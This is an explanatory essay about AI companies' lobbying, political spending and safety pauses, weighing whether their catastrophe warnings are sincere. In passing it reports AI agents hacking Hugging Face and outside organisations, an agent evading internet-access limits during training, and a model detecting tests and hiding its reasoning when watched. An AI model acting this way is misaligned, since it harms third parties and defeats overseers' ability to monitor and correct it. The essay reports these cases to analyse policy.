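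Horizon replied that it doesn't lobby or tell its fellows what to advise. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, denies that it works for any company's benefit. It has also said that its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle so that he wouldn't personally profit from them. But even if he doesn't profit, a billionaire donor can still have more influence over policy than most voters. The foundation also has personal ties to Anthropic, where its former head, Karnofsky, now works.

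Wilcox makes a similar charge about journalism. Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which offers news organisations grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company. Tarbell says its donors have no control over what the journalists write. Wilcox thinks readers should know who is paying, which is reasonable, but he doesn't identify a story that a donor changed. He also reports that DEY, a communications firm that had worked with people linked to MIRI, was seeking interviews for Coxon the day after he resigned. The firm's involvement makes the publicity less spontaneous than it looked, but doesn't connect it to Anthropic, which Coxon was criticising.

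These donors and the AI companies share some opinions and former colleagues, but often want different things. MIRI wants governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence. The companies also have their own ways of placing people in government. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation.

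Researchers who study influence also depend on foundations. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research institute that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Birhane's laboratory receives money from the MacArthur Foundation, Omidyar and Luminate. These funders belong to a different group of philanthropies and have different priorities from those behind Wei's study, but the two studies' findings about extinction still agree.

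## What the companies have asked lawmakers for

At the Senate's closed forum in September 2023, every executive in the room raised a hand in support of government regulation. This committed nobody to anything, because the question didn't specify who would have to do what. Bills have to specify this, and the companies have since taken positions on many of them.

The theories about the warnings predict different lobbying positions. A company that uses fear to hold back its competitors should support laws that burden small companies or open-weight developers, and oppose exemptions for them. One that believes its warnings should accept rules that slow it down or cost it money. A company that only wants to avoid regulation should ask for light obligations, one federal regulator instead of fifty state ones, and protection from lawsuits, whether or not its chief executive believes AI could cause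 extinction.

### OpenAI asks for a licence, then for relief

In his Senate testimony of May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Six days later he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published an essay that compared this agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should remain free to build less capable models without licences or audits. The plan therefore exempted the start-ups that Andreessen and Ng thought it would crush, provided the agency set the threshold above the capability of their models. If the threshold stayed fixed while ordinary models improved, nearly every developer would eventually need a licence.

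OpenAI had already lobbied on the European Union's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some drafts would have put general-purpose models in that class. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Time magazine obtained OpenAI's paper and published it in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved that month roughly matched OpenAI's position.

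OpenAI could defend these positions as consistent, because it wanted licences for future systems and light rules for the ones it was selling. But critics who work on present harms complain about that very combination.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first serious US bill on catastrophic risk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill posed little threat to small companies. Open-weight developers had more reason to worry, since early drafts seemed to make them responsible for whatever other people did with their models, but the final version required a shutdown switch only for copies that the developer still controlled.

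OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders responded that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

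Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked Wiener to drop penalties for unsafe conduct that hadn't yet caused harm and to scrap a proposed state agency. He made many of the changes it wanted. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to obey the law, said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

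OpenAI opposed a state law on the grounds, argued by Kwon, that the rules should be federal, but the federal arrangement it later proposed was voluntary. In March 2025 the company wrote to the White House about the administration's planned AI strategy. It proposed that developers who chose to work with the federal government should get relief from state laws on the security of frontier models.

A proposal in a federal budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Amodei had campaigned against the proposal.

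### The state laws that passed

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require audits or a shutdown switch. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it and said it would mostly formalise what leading developers already did. OpenAI didn't oppose it by name, but had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or an agreement with a federal testing centre.

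In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because nothing more had felt possible. He also wrote that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all deal with frontier models. He did not mention that in June 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticised RAISE as too broad and said that its fines might endanger smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. The other sponsor, Alex Bores, has since become one of Anthropic's sharper critics.

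OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most plainly over another Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for mass deaths or enormous financial damage if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had testified for the bill and that Anthropic opposed it. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, offered developers weaker protection. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court.

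| Law or proposal | Company positions | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adopted 2024 | OpenAI opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk | All general-purpose developers, with extra duties for the most powerful models and some exemptions for open ones |
| Federal licence, proposed 2023 | OpenAI proposed it | Developers above a capability line that nobody drew |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic lukewarm after amendments; Musk in favour | Models that cost over $100 million to train |
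| SB 53, law since 2025 | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count as compliance | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Federal relief from state laws, 2025 | OpenAI asked for it; Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban | States, with no duties for developers |
| SB 315, 2026 | Anthropic in favour | Frontier developers |
| SB 3444, 2026 | OpenAI in favour; Anthropic opposed | People harmed by AI, who would lose the right to sue |
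| White House accord, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

OpenAI's lobbying fits poorly with the theory that it wants to capture regulation to exclude small rivals. It proposed licences in May 2023, but has since lobbied mostly for lighter rules for itself. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is a poor example of raising rivals' costs, because the law mostly exempts start-ups and the largest developers can easily afford to comply.

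### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It began in June 2026 as part of a 269-page draft on AI in general. Tech Times says labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours, largely because it would have stopped states, for at least three years, from making new laws on how companies build AI models. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act in July, the same week that news of the Hugging Face attack broke. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the act the strongest federal regulation of the industry yet proposed.

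The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, with each tier also subject to the duties of those below it. A model counts as a frontier model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
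| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI in three years | Let a licensed independent organisation assess its safety measures continuously |

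These thresholds almost entirely exempt small rivals. A start-up that builds products on another company's model has no duties, however much it earns, and the growing challenger that suffered most in the earlier example of compliance costs would avoid the most expensive tier until it was very large. The thresholds also leave a gap, because every tier above the lowest requires revenue as well as spending. Safe Superintelligence has promised to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, so it could spend billions on an extremely dangerous model and still have only the lowest tier's duties.

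The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so over time some dangerous models may fall below the thresholds. The bill also treats the release of a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", which would require a new risk assessment, a modest and reasonable burden on open-weight developers.

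The independent organisations would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its next model to cure most diseases could use that definition to justify a very large risk. But the organisations would need a government licence, and to get one they would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funders.

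The government's strongest power under the bill is the emergency order, which works as follows:

1. An independent organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
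3. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. Anthropic was earning about $89 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the fine alone might not deter it, but wilful disobedience would also be a crime.

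In return, the bill would displace state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Its stated targets are SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says this is to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The bill would leave in place state laws on how people use AI and state laws that protect children.

The bill had not reached a vote by the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a package combining the bill with others. The article also quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, as saying that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. These duties also cost a large developer the least, since it already does most of the work.

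### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had published its own proposals in June, asking for compulsory tests for catastrophic risk, outside evaluators and disclosure of incidents (Anthropic, 2026). In his essay that month, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted a body like the Federal Aviation Administration to test them, with the power to block their release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the proposals, Anthropic argued that preemption of state laws should be "surgical".

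On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices, which the company confirmed was a version of the June proposals. The draft shared much of the FRONTIER Act's structure but differed on the questions that matter most in an emergency. The last column of this table shows what Amodei proposed six weeks later.

| Question | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) | Amodei's principles (November) |
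|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, with review afterwards | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A government agency, by a defined process |
| On what grounds? | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Much the same, for fewer kinds of incident | Unacceptable risk, or too much capability for the safeguards, even without imminent danger |
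| Who evaluates? | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves | Officials, or organisations with a government licence |
| What happens to state laws? | Loses rules on transparency, audits and incidents | Also loses the power to suspend models | States may go further in most areas |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) focused on the 50 victims and the $1 billion. That threshold is high, but Anthropic did not invent it, since both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use it. The draft was narrower than the FRONTIER Act, however, because it applied only to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical and nuclear weapons and some serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

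The procedure for blocking a model differed more. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the Commerce Department, even if it was sure of the danger, would have to persuade a judge in Washington, D.C., and that no other federal agency could halt the model on its own. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm to the developer, users and the public from blocking the model.

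Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the bill had made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it required the judge to weigh the harm from stopping a model but not the harm from letting it run, and that it would bar states from suspending a model. He thought these clauses together left the public less protected than existing law did. Nate Soares of MIRI made the same complaint. Eight states were already suing OpenAI that month, asking a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's draft might have ended the states' power to get such an order.

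Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, was kinder. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier developers had offered. Bullock thought it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did, and Hashim praised its provisions on security and on AI systems that do AI research. Both criticised the lack of licences. A company would choose and pay its own evaluator, and although the fee couldn't depend on the result, the company could still take the result into account when awarding the next contract. Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, addressed part of this problem by requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules.

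Anthropic warns more about catastrophe than any other company, yet it wrote such a bill. Mowshowitz concluded that it was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Bullock suggested, more sympathetically, that even someone who took the danger seriously might weaken the emergency powers if he expected a hostile president to abuse them. Anthropic had reason to expect such abuse in October, since it was in court with the Pentagon and had lost two of its models to a sudden export order in June.

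Worry about the White House would explain the judge, but not the unlicensed auditors or the ban on state orders. A company with only that worry could have left the states free to act. The draft also doesn't look much like an attempt to hurt competitors, because cheap and friendly audits burden no one. Most of its weak points would benefit OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as Anthropic.

One possible exception is a claim, in a post reproduced by the conservative site Hot Air, that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Meta says it used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, which it gave away in 2024, so the lower threshold would cover that model and the higher one would not. If the claim is right, and if no exemption for smaller companies offset the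 change, the draft would cover models well behind the frontier and some open-weight developers. The claim is doubtful, because Hashim and Bullock don't mention a lower threshold among the draft's main differences from the FRONTIER Act.

### Anthropic's reply

The reaction put Anthropic on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within days the company promised to revise the text. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics point by point in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted with his own comments.

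On preemption, Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft's wording had not been precise enough. Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut a model down. Cimino also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that doesn't limit state or federal regulation. The draft was perhaps an opening offer to them, in which case Anthropic conceded a lot before anyone had bargained for it. Alex Bores objected that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework allowed, since the framework said that Congress should not preempt state law without measures at least as strong as the strongest it contained.

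On blocking models, Cimino said Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can when a workplace is dangerous. The comparison is partly fair. Under American workplace-safety law, officials do go to a judge, but Mowshowitz notes that the judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about it. For AI, Mowshowitz thinks officials should stop the model first and argue about it later, because nobody can undo a permanent loss of control.

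Cimino added that the draft would leave export controls and other national-security powers intact. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's report that the draft would stop every other agency from halting a model on its own. A court's reading of those clauses would probably determine whether the June order against Fable 5 would have been legal under Anthropic's bill.

He also said the company had learnt from the summer's incidents, because its draft let a court halt a model that a developer was using only internally. Mowshowitz called this a big improvement on earlier rules, but the FRONTIER Act had already given the Secretary of Commerce that power in July. The draft was more useful in requiring developers to report any model that breaks out of its test environment and into outside systems. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack under that rule, even though the attack fell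 far below the threshold for blocking a model.

### From the accord to the five principles

While Anthropic was circulating its draft, the White House was offering a weaker accord. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump on September 29, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so it burdens only the companies that choose to comply.

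OpenAI's use of the accord shows the limits of such promises. On September 12, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as an employee. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said they fulfilled the accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks they may well do so but fall short of what Altman promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused.

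Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on November 30, asks for laws instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes the timing, a few weeks before the Democrats were due to take over both houses of Congress. The five principles are:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it, and disclose serious incidents publicly.
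2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit outside evaluators with the access of an employee, as Anthropic has promised to do.
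4. **A speed limit.** Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a significantly more capable model to build its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would decide which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, and would block models that were too capable for the safeguards they had.

The fifth principle goes furthest. It would let an agency stop a model because its developer had not yet shown that the safeguards were good enough, whereas the October draft required Commerce to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent. The new standard is much closer to how regulators treat aircraft and medicines. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states. The October draft would have limited how strict state rules could be.

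David Sacks said in response to the essay that Anthropic's lobbyists were pushing something different from what Amodei wrote, and the leaked draft supports that claim. But the difference is mostly evidence against his theory. In the draft, Anthropic had asked for less government power over AI companies than Amodei called for in public, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture would presumably have asked for more in private than it did in public.

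Anthropic's change of position has several possible causes. Cimino had said in October that the company was still working out how to turn Amodei's ideas on pacing into law, so the essay may just be the next stage of that work. The anger of its allies and some of its own staff must have been uncomfortable. The elections had made stronger rules more likely, and a company that expects rules has good reason to help write them, as the meatpackers did in 1906. Anthropic had also completed its share sale by then, so the essay could no longer deter buyers.

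People who take the danger seriously welcomed the essay but wanted more. Lifland (2026), who works for the non-profit AI Futures Project, called the essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and that a pause would be neither possible nor desirable. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower progress, longer than the United States' lead over China, so he wants a pause now and a serious attempt at an international agreement.

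Mowshowitz doubts that the first two principles would have much force, because a developer could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law while telling the regulator little. He points out that Anthropic already keeps two safety documents, one to comply with SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy.

Hot Air argues instead that the evaluators who understand frontier models mostly come from a small movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so a law requiring them would let Anthropic's friends supervise its competitors. The writer badly exaggerates these ties when he concludes that Anthropic controls the evaluators. But conflicts of interest are a real danger in such a small field, and regulators could reduce them by licensing evaluators and checking who pays them. The FRONTIER Act requires both, but the draft Anthropic circulated in October required neither.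 On this point, the charge of regulatory capture therefore fits that draft better than what the company's chief executive asked for in November.

Hot Air also complains that Amodei's rules would bind only American companies. The FRONTIER Act, at least, would apply to any developer that does business in or with the United States, though a Chinese company that posts its weights online would be hard to punish. Open-weight developers would have the most trouble with the fifth principle. An agency can block a closed model after release if it finds a new danger, but it would have to decide whether to block an open model before release.

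### The political money

Companies also support candidates and pay lobbyists, and this spending can show which rules they care about. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed $260,000 in federal lobbying and Anthropic disclosed $280,000. In 2025 each disclosed about $3 million, and Meta disclosed about $26 million. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

These totals don't show what lobbyists asked for, and some of the spending has nothing to do with catastrophe. For instance, Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in California in a year on policies that favour building data centres. Any developer would want such policies, whether or not it feared its own models.

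Election spending is easier to assign to a side.

| Source | Amount | What it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own count | One national framework in place of state AI laws, and candidates wary of strict rules |
| Meta | $65 million, of which it later took back $25 million | Candidates opposed to strict AI regulation, mainly in the states |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | Candidates who favour safety rules and oppose preemption without a strong federal standard |

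Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally, along with his wife. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead Public First Action, which exists largely to oppose Leading the Future.

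On these figures, industry money against strict rules exceeded Anthropic's by more than eight to one, even after Meta's withdrawal. This counts against the view that the AI industry as a whole is using fear to get itself regulated. It is also awkward for OpenAI, because Brockman co-wrote the 2023 essay that asked for something like a nuclear inspectorate, and two years later he helped finance the main campaign against much milder state laws.

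Anthropic may have spent $20 million on candidates who wanted safety laws because it believed its warnings, or because it expected those laws to hurt its competitors. Either way, the gift bought influence over the next Congress. But the laws mostly exempt small companies and apply to Anthropic in full, so supporting them would be an expensive way to gain an advantage over OpenAI and Google.

The Democrats won both houses in November, and Stanton quotes an observer who thinks voters sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". The result doesn't show that Public First Action's money worked, because both it and Leading the Future supported Republicans as well as Democrats, and most people were voting about other things. The Meta refund came before election day. Mowshowitz quotes the reporter Teddy Schleifer, who called it a cut of about 40% at the time. Meta may have decided that its message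 was unpopular, or that it had better uses for the money.

### Capture, sincerity or a preference for mild rules

OpenAI's record is the easiest to explain. Apart from the licence that Altman proposed in 2023, nearly everything it asked for would have lightened its own duties, from its paper on the AI Act to its support for the Illinois liability shield. An ordinary software company that had never mentioned extinction would probably have asked for much the same. This shows that Altman's warnings had little effect on what his company wanted from legislators, though they may still have been sincere.

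Anthropic's record is more mixed. It supported SB 53 and SB 315 and opposed both the ten-year ban on state laws and the liability shield. None of these positions would appeal to a company that wanted only to avoid regulation. They are also poor examples of regulatory capture, because the burdens fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors and hardly at all on small ones. But its amendments to SB 1047 and its October draft both weakened the government's power to act before a disaster, and a company that expects a disaster ought to want the government to have that power. Fear that officials would misuse it is a respectable reason for some of this, but a company with a lot of revenue at stake would give the same reason.

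The capture theory is strongest on questions that the bills leave for later. Under the FRONTIER Act, Amodei's principles or any similar law, an agency would have to decide who may act as an evaluator, how much computing power makes a model dangerous and what safeguards an open-weight model needs. Strict rules on open-weight models could hurt Meta and the Chinese developers a great deal and Anthropic very little. These decisions will attract less attention than the bills have, and the companies will be able to send more experts to the discussions than anyone else.

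## What the warnings have cost the companies that make them

Delaying a model costs a company money immediately, while taking a position on a bill costs little unless the bill passes, and issuing a warning costs even less. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026, and Anthropic also lost the Pentagon as a customer. These losses are evidence of sincerity only if a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have avoided such losses.

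### How a cost can reveal a belief

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from "cheap talk", meaning claims the speaker can make without penalty whether or not they are true. In their simplest example, an expert knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. The listener knows this and allows for it. The expert can still convey roughly where the number lies if the amount is small, but nothing the expert says is informative if it is a quarter or more. Cheap talk can therefore be useful, but it becomes less so as the speaker's and the listener's interests move further apart. An executive who wants investors to overestimate his technology is a poor source on how powerful it is, even when he is right.

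Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a signal's cost can make it informative. Employers in his model can't tell which applicants are able, but education costs able applicants less because they find it easier. Suppose employers pay $10,000 more to anyone with an extra year and a half of education, which costs an able applicant $7,500 and anyone else $15,000. Only able applicants will get the extra education, so it identifies them even if they learn nothing from it.

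A signal separates sincere AI companies from insincere ones only if it costs an insincere company more than it is worth to that company. A six-week delay costs both kinds of company the same revenue. Both gain a better reputation, but the sincere company also gets a lower chance of catastrophe, which it values. A delay therefore distinguishes them if it costs more than the reputation is worth and less than the sincere company would pay for safety.

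In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied this reasoning to AI and distinguished four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can also incur sunk costs, which it never gets back; instalment costs, which continue into the future; or reducible costs, which it may recover later if things go well.

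"Decoding Intentions," a paper co-written by Helen Toner, argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up revenue. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision not to release an early version of Claude in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude came out the following March. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper was published, and Altman complained to her that it had harmed the company.

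### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical group of 200 AI companies, half are sincere (they believe their warnings and want to act on them) and half are strategic (they warn for gain). If 90% of the sincere companies and 70% of the strategic ones warn of catastrophe, 160 companies warn, of which 90 are sincere. A warning raises the probability that a company is sincere only from 50% to 56%, because most companies of both kinds warn.

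Now suppose half of the sincere companies would accept a costly delay, but only 10% of the strategic ones. Of the companies that warned, 45 sincere and 7 strategic ones delay. The probability that a company is sincere, given that it has done both, is 45 out of 52, or about 87%. (This assumes that, among companies of the same kind, those that warn are no more or less likely to delay.)

The result depends entirely on how often a strategic company would do the same thing, as some variations show.

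| What a company does after warning | Sincere companies that would do it | Strategic companies that would do it | Probability that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a costly delay that nothing forced on it | 50% | 10% | 87% |
| Delays after an embarrassing accident | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Delays when it expects investors to reward it | 60% | 50% | 61% |
| Carries on as before | 50% | 90% | 42% |

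Even if a company carries on as before, the probability falls only to 42%, because a sincere company may have a reason not to stop. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a formal model of such a race. In one of the model's four outcomes, both sides would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't.

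Nobody knows the real percentages, and one executive can have both motives. But the example shows what to ask about each cost.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Rodriguez calls the decision expensive and admirable, and says the company made it because it had found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. In late September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models.

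Both pauses followed incidents that OpenAI could not ignore. Even a company that cared only about money would want to know why its agents were breaking into other people's computers before training more of them, if only because the victims might sue, so the pauses belong near the second row of the table. They would have been stronger evidence if OpenAI had paused before anything went wrong.

OpenAI then weakened the signal further by releasing Astra in September, after testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Rodriguez reports that the model detected that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. An indifferent company would have released the model, but a sincere one might have as well if it trusted its other safeguards.

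The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive, because OpenAI had finished the model and planned to start selling it in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI halted the rollout after its own researchers raised concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The news came out through the Wall Street Journal, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have cancelled the release for publicity. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, since a bank, for example, doesn't want software that attacks a stranger's server. Ordinary concern about quality and lawsuits could explain the decision without any fear of catastrophe.

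Anthropic's first pause of the year was similar. KTVU reported that Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found in July that Claude had broken into three organisations. The company then stopped outside testing of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier simulated training environments for several weeks. To its credit, it had disclosed the break-ins itself, but it could hardly have continued without making changes.

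### Anthropic's six weeks

The pretraining delay Anthropic announced on November 30 is the best candidate for a costly signal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for them than it then had. He says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

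Anthropic also reassigned staff. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the second group is only about 2% of its staff, but it is probably a much larger share of the people who know how to train a frontier model. This is an instalment cost in the sense of *Decoding Intentions*, because it continues for as long as those people work on something else. The reassignments would also be difficult to fake in front of their former colleagues.

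Amodei's word is the main evidence that nothing forced the delay. Nolan reports a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company didn't confirm them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or based on mistakes. Pressure from critics is better documented. More than a hundred people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing, with Coxon among the speakers, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Such pressure gives a company reason to make a gesture whether or not it agrees with its critics.

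Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic really lost six weeks, because a deliberate delay looks the same as a missed deadline from outside. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. A post on X that Hot Air reproduces says the company missed its schedule and "rebrands the delay as heroic moral restraint".

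There are two reasons to doubt that the delay is a sham. Someone at the company would know, and its staff have been willing to speak out. Anthropic's shares also now trade publicly, so investors could sue over a false statement about its next model, given how important that model is. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by recording when a company plans to start a training run and when it does. But Mowshowitz complains that the companies haven't given evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

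Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the six-week delay was real and the next model would have raised revenue by a tenth, the delay cost roughly $800 million. Some of that time also protected Anthropic's business, because it was spent securing the model's weights, which a thief could copy to get the product without paying to develop it. Alignment work also makes a model more obedient, which customers like. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei also described "costly delays" in launching models, but that Anthropic had still updated its best ones in recent months.

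Amodei wanted credit for the delay, and he presented it in a long essay as proof that Anthropic believed in the laws it was asking for. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding more than $200 billion to the company's value on paper. Other news may explain much of the rise, and Anthropic could not have counted on it. But if investors do reward restraint, the next company to announce a delay will be giving up much less, so its delay will be weaker evidence of what it believes.

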